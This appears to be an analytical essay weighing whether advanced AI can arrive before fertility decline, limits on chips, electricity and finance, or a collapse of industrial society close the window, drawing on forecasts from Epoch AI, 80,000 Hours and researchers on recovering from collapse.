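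Another of Hanson's readers argued that better institutions could produce more innovation than today even with a tenth of the population, and that historically innovation caused population growth more than the reverse. Hanson had partly answered this in the post, noting that companies and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success. The failure of many local policies does not show that the whole world is already using its talent well, especially when so many people never get the education to do research. But nobody has shown how to raise research productivity several times over, and in Jones's case studies it fell.

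Slower innovation prolongs exposure to state risks, such as the danger of nuclear war. A world that takes twice as long to develop protective technologies is exposed for twice as long, however few people are alive. Another objection is that slower innovation may not matter, because if half as many people are alive each year, half the pace gives the same progress per year of human life. That is a reasonable way to judge living standards, but it leaves out the longer exposure to risk.

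### Will fertility stay low?

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) present the most pessimistic recent evidence in *Terra Incognita*. They estimate that world fertility is now probably below replacement for the first time in history. They separated fertility trends since 1950 in 236 countries and territories into a common part and a part specific to each. The common part peaked in 1978. The specific trends now drive the decline, and 219 of them point downward, with none leveling off. The recent fall has been largest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, the groups that demographers had expected to keep world fertility up.

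Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life causes low fertility by making it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in behavior then have large effects. If half of women have one child fewer, average fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman. The two researchers see no economic force that would return it to the replacement level of 2.1. This may be because, as in Jones's model, parents consider their own enjoyment of children but not the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else, so they may have fewer than would be best for society. In Jones's example, the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year when growth of 1.74 percent would be best, although he warns against taking the numbers too seriously.

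Past recoveries have rarely lasted. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) identifies 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped below 1.5 again. Much of the rise in the 2000s came from a slowdown in the shift toward later births, which had kept yearly fertility below the number of children women would eventually have. *The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin, 2025) likewise finds few increases in recent history, most of them after wars or economic slumps. Romania's sudden ban on abortion in the 1960s caused a temporary spike.

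Governments may find the decline hard to reverse because money is only part of the cause. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) attribute it less to costs or particular policies than to changing priorities, with parenthood becoming less central to adult life. Subsidies can make raising children easier without persuading many people to have more.

None of this shows that fertility will stay low for centuries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick do not know whether it will recover. Their best guess is a small rebound, to about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, but they add that AI or changes in the makeup of the population could change this. Suppose, for example, that a group with large families makes up 1 percent of the world and grows by 2 percent a year while everyone else shrinks by 1 percent.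 World population would fall for about 130 years, to 40 percent of its starting size, and then rise. This would happen only if the group's descendants kept having large families, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect even very religious societies to sustain only about 1.8 children per woman.

### Projections and the deadline

Demographers can predict when the population will peak more reliably than geologists can predict when an ore will run out, because everyone who will be over 20 in 2045 has already been born. Their forecasts still differ by about three decades. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026).

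Part of the disagreement is about current births, which many countries record poorly. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists three estimates of current world fertility, from 2.2 to 2.29. Fernández-Villaverde considers the UN's data unreliable. In AEI's *the global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, he puts the world's replacement rate near 2.2. This is higher than in rich countries because more girls and young women die and some parents abort female fetuses. The UN has been moving toward his view. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, it now gives an 80 percent chance that population will peak this century, up from 30 percent a decade earlier.

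How fast population falls after its peak matters as much as when it peaks. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) presents projections to 2300 by Samir KC, a researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 and population peaks around 2080, then falls by 58 percent between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. The world had roughly that many people in the late 1970s, when it already had plenty of research and a semiconductor industry. Other scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion, so projections this far ahead mainly illustrate the effects of different fertility rates.

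KC's central scenario implies that the population would halve about every 160 years after its peak. With a peak in 2080, Hanson's formula then gives about 124 years' worth of remaining innovation, more than the century that Hanson gave as the maximum. With a peak in 2056 and a halving every 60 years, it gives about 73 years' worth. Both calculations assume full growth until the peak, although aging would probably slow the economy earlier.

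Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to achieve human-level AI in the time left, and warned that policies to slow AI would make it harder. Most current forecasts put advanced AI within the next few decades, well inside even Hanson's shortest estimate of that time. A ten-year pause would use up ten of at least 58 years' worth of innovation. Population decline is therefore a weak objection to a ten-year pause, but a more serious one to a ban meant to last for generations.

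## Whether AI will arrive before its own inputs run short

AI development depends on chips, electricity, training data, money and places to build, all of which could run short much sooner than ores or people. AI has improved largely because companies use far more of these inputs every year, and growth that fast can't last. Some forecasters therefore expect advanced AI either to arrive by about 2030 or to take much longer as progress slows.

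### The argument for 2030

Benjamin Todd makes this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and updated in October 2026. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. Better methods have also made each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains have increased effective computing power about twelvefold a year.

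Both gains depend on inputs that must keep multiplying. More computing power requires more spending and chips, and better methods require more researchers because each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and few fields could keep hiring at that rate. Todd expects growth in these inputs to slow between 2028 and 2032, unless AI by then earns enough to pay for its own expansion and does much of the research.

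If growth in computing power slows, the chance that advanced AI arrives in any given year will fall. Suppose computing power triples every year for four years and then grows by 50 percent a year, a rate Todd considers possible. It would increase 81-fold in the first four years but only about 58-fold in the next ten. If each doubling of computing power has a similar chance of producing advanced AI, the next few years account for an unusually large share of the total chance.

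Todd gives very rough odds: 40 percent that AI transforms the world within the next few years, 30 percent that it does so later but before 2036, and 30 percent for everything else. He says these figures could easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. The argument shows that the coming years matter more than later ones, but it can't show that advanced AI can be built in that time.

### How large a training run could be by 2030

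In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by the end of the decade. It measures the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
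| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

The last limit exists because a larger model must do more steps in sequence, and each step takes a minimum time. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected electricity to run short first and chips second, but its estimated ranges for the limits overlap so much that this order is a judgment.

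A run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, somewhat more than the city of San Diego draws on average.) Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 27 megawatts, or 0.027 gigawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but chips would be about four times more efficient, less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and training would last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama did.

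### Years left before a ceiling

If an input is now at x, its ceiling is C, and it multiplies by g every year, the number of years before it reaches the ceiling is

T = ln(C/x) / ln(g)

The formula for reserves measured how long a stock would last. This one applies to a yearly flow, such as electricity, which stops growing at the ceiling but doesn't run out.

The best current figure for x comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It estimates that the largest site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, could supply 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. This capacity only approximates the power used by the largest training run, because one site can do several jobs at once and one run can use several sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives two figures for the growth rate, g. As of 2025, the power needed to train leading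 models was doubling every year. The record capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which makes g about 2.3.

With a ceiling of 5 gigawatts and yearly doubling, T is ln(5/1.037)/ln(2), or about 2.3 years. The table repeats the calculation for higher ceilings.

| Ceiling | Gigawatts | Doubling every year | Doubling every ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site in the 2024 analysis | 5 | 2.3 years (early 2029) | 1.9 years (late 2028) |
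| Top of the forecast range for the largest run in 2030 | 16 | 3.9 years (late 2030) | 3.3 years (early 2030) |
| Largest US network in the 2024 analysis | 45 | 5.4 years (2032) | 4.5 years (2031) |
| Average US electricity output in 2023 | 477 | 8.8 years (2035) | 7.4 years (2034) |

The 16-gigawatt figure comes from a joint study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

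Large errors in the ceiling or the starting point change the dates only slightly. Doubling the ceiling adds one doubling time, which is a year or less. If the largest run used only half of the New Carlisle site, that would also add at most a year. Even all the electricity in the United States would not sustain the present growth rate beyond the mid-2030s.

Growth in the size of the largest AI sites may already be slowing. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would mean capacity doubling in about 16 months, compared with ten months until now. But Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and companies have built some large sites in under two years, so a bigger one could still open by then.

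Computing power could grow by about 40 percent a year even with a fixed electricity supply, for as long as chips kept improving at their current rate. Epoch AI finds that newer chips do about 40 percent more work per watt each year, so the record computing capacity of a single site, which doubles every seven months, is growing faster than its power.

### Which input runs short first

Evidence from 2026 suggests that chips will probably run short first, around 2028. In April 2025, electricity looked like the tightest limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. If that pace continued, the largest system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

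The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced production capacity for phone chips, so AI chip production could grow quickly by taking over a larger share. But AI chips now take up about half of that capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so taking over the rest would allow only one more doubling.

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If better designs add 30 to 60 percent a year, chip production has to grow 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year to supply the rest. By the formula, AI would then need all of TSMC's present advanced capacity within 1.1 to 1.6 years. New factories will push the date back somewhat.

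After that, the chip industry could expand only as fast as it could build and equip factories. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most complicated machines in these factories, which print circuits onto silicon. Todd thinks that ASML at full capacity might support growth in world chip production of only 20 percent a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30 percent a year, computing power would grow by about 50 percent a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the supply of researchers also stopped growing quickly.

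The leading developers could increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole for a while by using a larger share of all AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Using all of it would give them three to five times as much, but they could make that gain only once.

**Electricity.** Power plants take years to build, but developers have more ways around a shortage of electricity than around a shortage of chips. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so Todd argues companies could pay two or three times the usual price. According to an estimate in the 2024 analysis, a developer could arrange new gas or solar plants within three to five years. Companies could also spread one training run over many sites. Epoch AI has since described how a dozen sites, thousands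 of kilometers apart, could together supply 10 gigawatts.

National electricity supply is a more distant problem. Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028 if sales hold at their present level. A tenfold increase from there would take 40 percent and require a huge construction program. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each step up takes longer as projects get bigger. xAI built its first large system, Colossus, in 122 days, but very large data centers usually take one to three years, and a few take longer.

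**Data.** The 2024 analysis estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion words and will grow by 50% by 2030. Developers have partly overcome this limit by using models to generate training data. For example, a model attempts 100,000 math problems, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the next model on the correct solutions. This works well where answers are easy to check. Good training data is still scarce in business strategy and management, where results may take years to appear. Data may therefore limit which jobs AI can learn more than it limits the size of training runs.

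Money is one input that could run short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that price, a 5-gigawatt site would cost about $220 billion and a 45-gigawatt network about $2 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, in June 2026 capital spending at five large technology companies was on course in the third quarter to exceed the cash from their operations. The companies would then need loans, outside investors or higher revenue to increase spending further.

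Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Customers appear to want AI output faster than companies can supply it, which supports that view. But spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion a year in 2.3 years, around the start of 2029.

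Money could also disappear more suddenly than any other input. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend. A financial panic could stop construction well before chips run short, but nobody can calculate when one might happen.

**Local consent.** Companies also need places to build data centers, and local opposition to them has grown in the United States. Residents usually object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

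When a town refuses a data center, the developer can look for another site, so local refusals are more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to limit how much gets built. Opposition would matter much more if all the towns with good grid connections refused, or if states or the federal government adopted their own restrictions. It may also grow as the sites get larger. 80,000 Hours suggests that a huge regulatory crackdown driven by popular opposition could delay AI a lot, though probably not forever.

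Some companies hope to avoid these conflicts by putting data centers in orbit. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for solar-powered satellites carrying its AI chips. Google said that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth, and that the system would put less strain on resources on the ground. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, has asked US regulators to approve up to a million data-center satellites. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that electricity on Earth could not meet AI's needs without hardship for communities and the environment.

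Orbital data centers would not need local consent or a grid connection, but they would use the same chips as data centers on the ground, so they would not ease the chip shortage that is likely to come first. They are also unlikely to matter before 2030. Google planned to start with two test satellites by early 2027, and thought launches might become cheap enough for orbital data centers by the mid-2030s.

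### When forecasters expect advanced AI

AI's present abilities are very uneven. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the software and research tasks that models can complete by how long they take a human expert. As of September 2026, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks of more than 16 hours, but reached 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about three hours. These lengths have doubled about every four months since 2024. If that continued, models would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability around the middle of 2028. 80,000 Hours notes that most office jobs also involve vague goals, long projects and coordination with other people, and that AI is worse at these.

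Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with events. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054, but AI solved a problem at that level in September 2026.

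Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or total economic output by now. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in yearly revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. This forecasting record is therefore a good reason to expect further surprises in mathematics and programming, but a weaker reason to expect AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

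The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that the first will quickly lead to the second. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason is that AI already speeds up its own development. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the gain to the company's use of AI.

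Patel's other reason is that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI now does well. Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove results but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, whether or not anyone understands why. This is a good reply for small experiments, but it is less convincing for methods that must be tested at full scale, since each test uses a lot of scarce computing power.

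In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. He puts the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent, and considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

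Their main disagreement is about whether AI could improve itself very quickly with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. If it could, a chip shortage in 2028 would hardly matter, because better software would make up for the missing hardware. But if AI research needs ever more computing power for experiments, the shortage would slow AI systems doing research just as it slows human researchers. Erdil thinks the evidence does not yet justify much confidence in such rapid self-improvement.

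Kokotajlo's own record supports a somewhat later date than he first published. *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, described AI going from full automation of programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the transition to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, unless AI's own contribution to research makes up for the slowdown.

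### A slowdown is different from a closed window

All these forecasts fall before the estimated dates for limits on industrial society, except the recalibrated World3 model's date of 2024 to 2030, which is unreliable. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is 16 years before even the early estimate of peak population and 160 years before phosphorus ore might run out. The assumption that advanced AI can arrive first is therefore well supported, although a sudden collapse is possible at any time.

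Shortages of AI's own inputs would delay advanced AI but not prevent it. Existing chips and power plants would keep working after growth slowed, and the industry would keep adding more. Suppose advanced AI needs a hundred times the computing power available now. If computing power tripled every year, reaching that level would take 4.2 years, until early 2031. If it grew by only 50 percent a year from now on, it would take 11.4 years, until 2038. Todd similarly thinks most of the obstacles could push advanced AI into the late 2030s but could eventually be overcome.

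Money or computing power alone might also not be enough if advanced AI needs a new idea. Progress could then stall for decades, but researchers could still return to the problem, as they have before. In the early 2000s the field seemed dead, until researchers combined ideas from the 1970s and 1980s with far more data and computing power.

A war over Taiwan could destroy most of the factories that make AI chips. 80,000 Hours suggests that new factories in the United States could restore supply within a couple of years. That may be optimistic, given how few companies can make the equipment these factories need. But even a ten-year interruption would only postpone AI, as long as the people, suppliers and wealth needed to rebuild survived.

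The prospect of a slowdown around 2030 is therefore a weak reason to hurry. Missing that date would delay AI by years, and the main danger in those years is that something else destroys industrial society first. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a permanent collapse would be about 0.4 percent by the end of 2030 and 1.4 percent by the end of 2040, so a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point.

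## Whether a collapse would end the chance for good

If industrial society collapsed before advanced AI arrived, the chance to build AI would be lost forever only if nobody could rebuild. Hoyle (1964), in *Of Men and Galaxies*, was certain that nobody could. He wrote that once the coal, oil and high-grade ores were gone, no species could climb from primitive conditions to high technology, which made the climb a "one-shot affair". He thought the same would be true on every other planet with intelligent life.

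Hoyle was answering the suggestion that another species would take over if humans failed. That species would start without books or tools, and without knowing that anyone had ever generated electricity. Human survivors of a collapse would have a great deal of such help, so Hoyle could be wrong about people even if he was right about other species. He also wrote that the fuels and ores were gone or soon would be, but 62 years later the world still mines coal on a huge scale.

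In 2002, Bostrom used the word "crunch" for any outcome in which human life continues but people permanently lose the ability to progress far beyond their present condition. Possible causes included resource depletion after a collapse and a world government that suppressed new technology. He judged crunches much less likely than "bangs", his term for sudden extinction, but didn't calculate the odds of either. He thought crunches deserved a closer look only if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

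### Was coal indispensable?

The most detailed case for Hoyle's view comes from the search for alien civilizations. The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations astronomers could detect in our galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets. *The Drake equation and fossil fuels* argues that coal should be one of these factors, because a planet's inhabitants could not industrialize without large deposits near the surface.

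The argument relies on the energy researcher Vaclav Smil's figures for power density, the power a fuel source supplies per unit of land. Plants store less than 0.5 percent of the sunlight that reaches them, so a forest can supply at most about 0.5 watts of wood fuel per square meter. Premodern cities used 20 to 30 watts per square meter for heating, cooking and manufacturing, so they needed forests about fifty times their own area. Coal mines supply 1,000 to 10,000 watts per square meter. Oil could not have replaced coal at the start because most of it lies too deep. A typical oil well in the twentieth century was about 1,070 meters deep and required steel drills, while early coal mines were often less than 30 meters deep.

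The paper's figure for the forest needed to supply British ironmakers in 1720 must be wrong. They needed 830,000 tons of wood a year, and the paper gives the forest area required as nearly 180,000 square kilometers, which is most of the island of Great Britain. That is less than five tons per square kilometer a year. At 0.5 watts per square meter, a square kilometer grows roughly 900 tons a year, so about 1,000 square kilometers would have been enough, or 5,000 if the trees grew at a fifth of that rate. The 180,000 figure may belong to the much bigger American iron industry of a later period, which the paper mentions next.

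With this correction, Britain had plenty of land to make iron with charcoal on the scale of 1720, but not enough to make a hundred times as much, which would have taken 100,000 to 500,000 square kilometers. Coal was important because it allowed industry to keep growing.

Historians disagree about whether coal was essential even for that, as the researcher Luisa Rodriguez describes in a 2022 draft on recovery from collapse. Some think an expanding market was enough, and that ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China could have industrialized with better luck. Others believe natural resources were critical. A more demanding theory is that industrialization required Britain's combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention, which might rarely occur again. A single industrial revolution is too little evidence to settle the question, especially since ideas and goods traveled so widely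 in the eighteenth century that it would have spread before another could start independently.

All these theories are about people who had never seen an engine. The first steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Survivors could copy a far more efficient engine from a wreck or a drawing and get more work from each ton of wood or coal. A second industrialization would therefore need cheap coal much less than the first did.

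### What survivors would inherit

Hoyle's argument is weakest on metals. Mining brings metal to the surface, where most of it stays. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book on rebuilding civilization, told 80,000 Hours that even badly corroded metal is in effect a rich ore, and that people could still smelt the frame of a ruined skyscraper a thousand years later. Copper wire is almost pure copper, while most copper ore mined today contains less than 1 percent. Materials that people scatter or use in tiny amounts, such as phosphorus in fertilizer and the rarer metals in electronics, would be harder to recover. Sulfur would also be harder to get, because miners have emptied most of the accessible volcanic deposits, but Rodriguez notes that survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral.

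Survivors could also generate electricity without coal. According to Rodriguez, researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Melting a ton of steel, mostly scrap, in an electric furnace takes about 500 kilowatt-hours, so one windmill could in principle provide enough energy for 100 tons a year. But these furnaces need power in short, intense bursts, so a hydroelectric dam would suit them better.

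Heat is a harder problem. Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, asked whether people could industrialize again without coal, oil or gas. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Steel, cement and glass all require very high temperatures. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can boil water for a turbine, but they can hardly reach the temperature of a blast furnace, according to an extract in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015). Solar panels would come much later, because making silicon pure enough for them takes much the same technology as making computer chips.

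The remaining option is wood. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* describes how Brazil already runs blast furnaces on charcoal, mainly from fast-growing eucalyptus. This shows that charcoal iron works on an industrial scale, but not that a country could begin with charcoal, since Brazil's plantations and furnaces depend on machines that other people built with fossil fuels.

The energy that wood could supply per person depends on the population. Rodriguez puts the average European's energy use at about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant 4.6 kilowatts. The table shows how much forest it would take to supply everyone at that level from wood alone, at the maximum yield and at a fifth of it. The world has 149 million square kilometers of land, of which about 40 million are forest.

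| Population | Forest at 0.5 watts per square meter (million km²) | Forest at 0.1 watts per square meter (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 500 million | 4.6 | 23 |
| 8 billion | 73 | 365 |

After a collapse that killed 99 percent of people, the survivors would have ample wood, and Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. The supply would be tight for half a billion people and hopelessly inadequate for today's population. Turning wood into charcoal loses much of its energy, which would increase the forest area needed, while wind and water power would reduce it.

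This is a particular difficulty for AI because leading chip-makers rely on billions of customers to pay for their factories. A society of 80 million could have enough wood to make steel and still be far too small to support such an industry. It would need to grow, and growth would bring back the fuel shortage that pushed Britain from wood to coal. Water and wind power might overcome that shortage, but no country has ever industrialized on water, wind and charcoal alone.

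Surviving knowledge would save a lot of time in rebuilding. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide. About 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books kept in a dry climate could last for centuries. Survivors could also take apart the machines around them. The first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but someone who found a good screw could use it to cut more.

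But books and examples don't always preserve a skill. The Romans left great concrete buildings standing, but builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete until 1824. Much practical knowledge is never written down, and in a small population it can disappear when a few experts die. Dartnell adds that library books mostly cover how to do things with modern equipment, and include little about the simpler steps that survivors would need first.

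### How much coal is left

Survivors may still have coal. Rodriguez reports that North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Great Britain produced in 1850. Halstead (2022), in *Should we buy coal mines?*, puts the mine's output at 66 million tons, which is still more than Britain's.

The comparison overstates how well off survivors would be. The mine relies on enormous excavators and on railways to distant power stations, and people with picks and carts would produce far less. Its coal is also younger than most of the coal that powered the Industrial Revolution and contains less energy per ton. *The Drake equation and fossil fuels* describes coal of this kind as less suitable for industry.

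Estimates of the world's coal do not usually show how much people could dig with simple tools. Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* estimates that all recoverable fossil fuels together contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. The world burns about 10 billion tonnes a year, so they would last 100 to 300 years at the present rate. Dartnell believes that plenty of coal remains close to the surface, especially in China and Russia, but that most of the easily reached oil is gone. Hoyle was therefore largely right about oil and, so far, wrong about coal.

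The location of the remaining coal would matter more than the world total. Britain's miners exhausted its shallow seams in the nineteenth century, so survivors there could not industrialize the way their ancestors did. Survivors in Wyoming might have coal but few people and no seaport. A second industrial revolution would probably have to start outside Britain.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that people should stop using fossil fuels quickly, partly to leave some for survivors of a later collapse. New deposits would not form in time, because ordinary black coal takes tens of millions of years to develop. MacAskill also proposed buying a coal mine in order to close it. Halstead spent about 50 hours investigating the idea, spoke to more than ten experts and concluded that there were few opportunities to do this. A 20-year lease on the North Antelope Rochelle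 mine would cost more than $6 billion, and holders of leases on US federal land lose them if they don't mine. American coal output had also been falling for over a decade, and much of the coal may therefore stay in the ground even if nobody buys a mine to close it.

A fall in demand for coal would therefore help survivors of a future collapse more than any purchase would. If cheap renewable energy replaces coal this century, most of the coal that Hoyle expected to disappear will remain. Otherwise, the later a collapse comes, the worse the prospects for rebuilding will be.

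### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez made the most explicit estimate of the time to recover in a draft written in 2019 and 2020, then published it in 2022 with a note that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. By then Rodriguez thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

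The estimate assumes a severe collapse in which survivors lose industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. Farming appeared independently in several parts of the world once the climate became stable, so Rodriguez expects it to return within years if the climate allows. Industry appeared only once, roughly 10,000 years after farming began. Rodriguez takes 10,000 years as the average wait for the right conditions and asks how much shorter or longer the wait would be for people living among the remains of an earlier civilization.

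| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these factors gives a recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the first industrialization, or 100 to 3,700 years. In Rodriguez's pessimistic version, Britain industrialized unusually early by luck and the average wait for industrialization is 90,000 years, so recovery takes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

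Most of the acceleration comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method. Rodriguez calls that part very speculative. Without it, the combined effect ranges from about half to nine times the original speed, and the main estimate becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. Books would not last that long unless people kept copying them, so a slow recovery could lose one of the advantages the estimate relies on.

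Rodriguez then compares the recovery time with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe people out. If that rate is 1 in 870,000 a year, an upper limit based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the chance of recovering before extinction is between 97 and 99.99 percent. With a much more cautious upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of recovery could be as low as 32 percent.

These percentages are based on the assumption that industry will eventually return if people survive long enough. They measure the chance of running out of time and leave out Hoyle's worry that survivors might permanently lack something essential. A ruined climate or a shortage of usable fuel could keep the chance of industrializing near zero in every century, so surviving longer would make little difference. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't rebut Hoyle's argument, although the evidence on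 scrap, electricity and remaining coal partly does.

Many collapses would be milder than the one Rodriguez describes. If some regions kept their farms, schools and a few power stations, they might recover in decades or centuries. One reader of the draft expected that in most cases survivors would regain technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years. That seems too fast, given how many suppliers a modern factory needs, but the speed of recovery would depend strongly on what the collapse destroyed.

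### An estimate of 0.1 percent

The only overall estimate in this debate comes from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the discussion of *Should we buy coal mines?* The commenter, Owen, who is apparently the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, put the chance of a collapse in the relevant period at 2 percent and the chance that industry would never recover from one at 5 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.1 percent chance of a permanent collapse.

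The comment is mainly about collapses that happen more than fifty years from now but before advanced AI transforms the world; an earlier collapse would leave plenty of coal. Most of the 2 percent therefore comes from futures in which advanced AI takes a very long time to arrive. He also assumed that people will eventually use 95 percent of the coal they can mine, which may be too high if demand keeps falling.

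He estimated that doubling the fossil fuels left in the ground would prevent only about 5 percent of the permanent collapses, reducing the overall risk from 0.1 to 0.095 percent. Keeping an extra 1 percent of the world's coal in the ground would cost about $500 billion, by his estimate, and he concluded that research on clean energy would be a far better use of money.

He called the calculation "pretty scrappy", and no data supports either of its main inputs, but it still helps show which assumption matters. If Hoyle were right and no collapse allowed a recovery, the overall risk would rise from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. If the chance of collapse were 10 percent and the chance of no recovery stayed at 5 percent, the risk would be 0.5 percent. It would reach 5 percent if collapse were fairly likely, at 10 percent, and half of all collapses were permanent.

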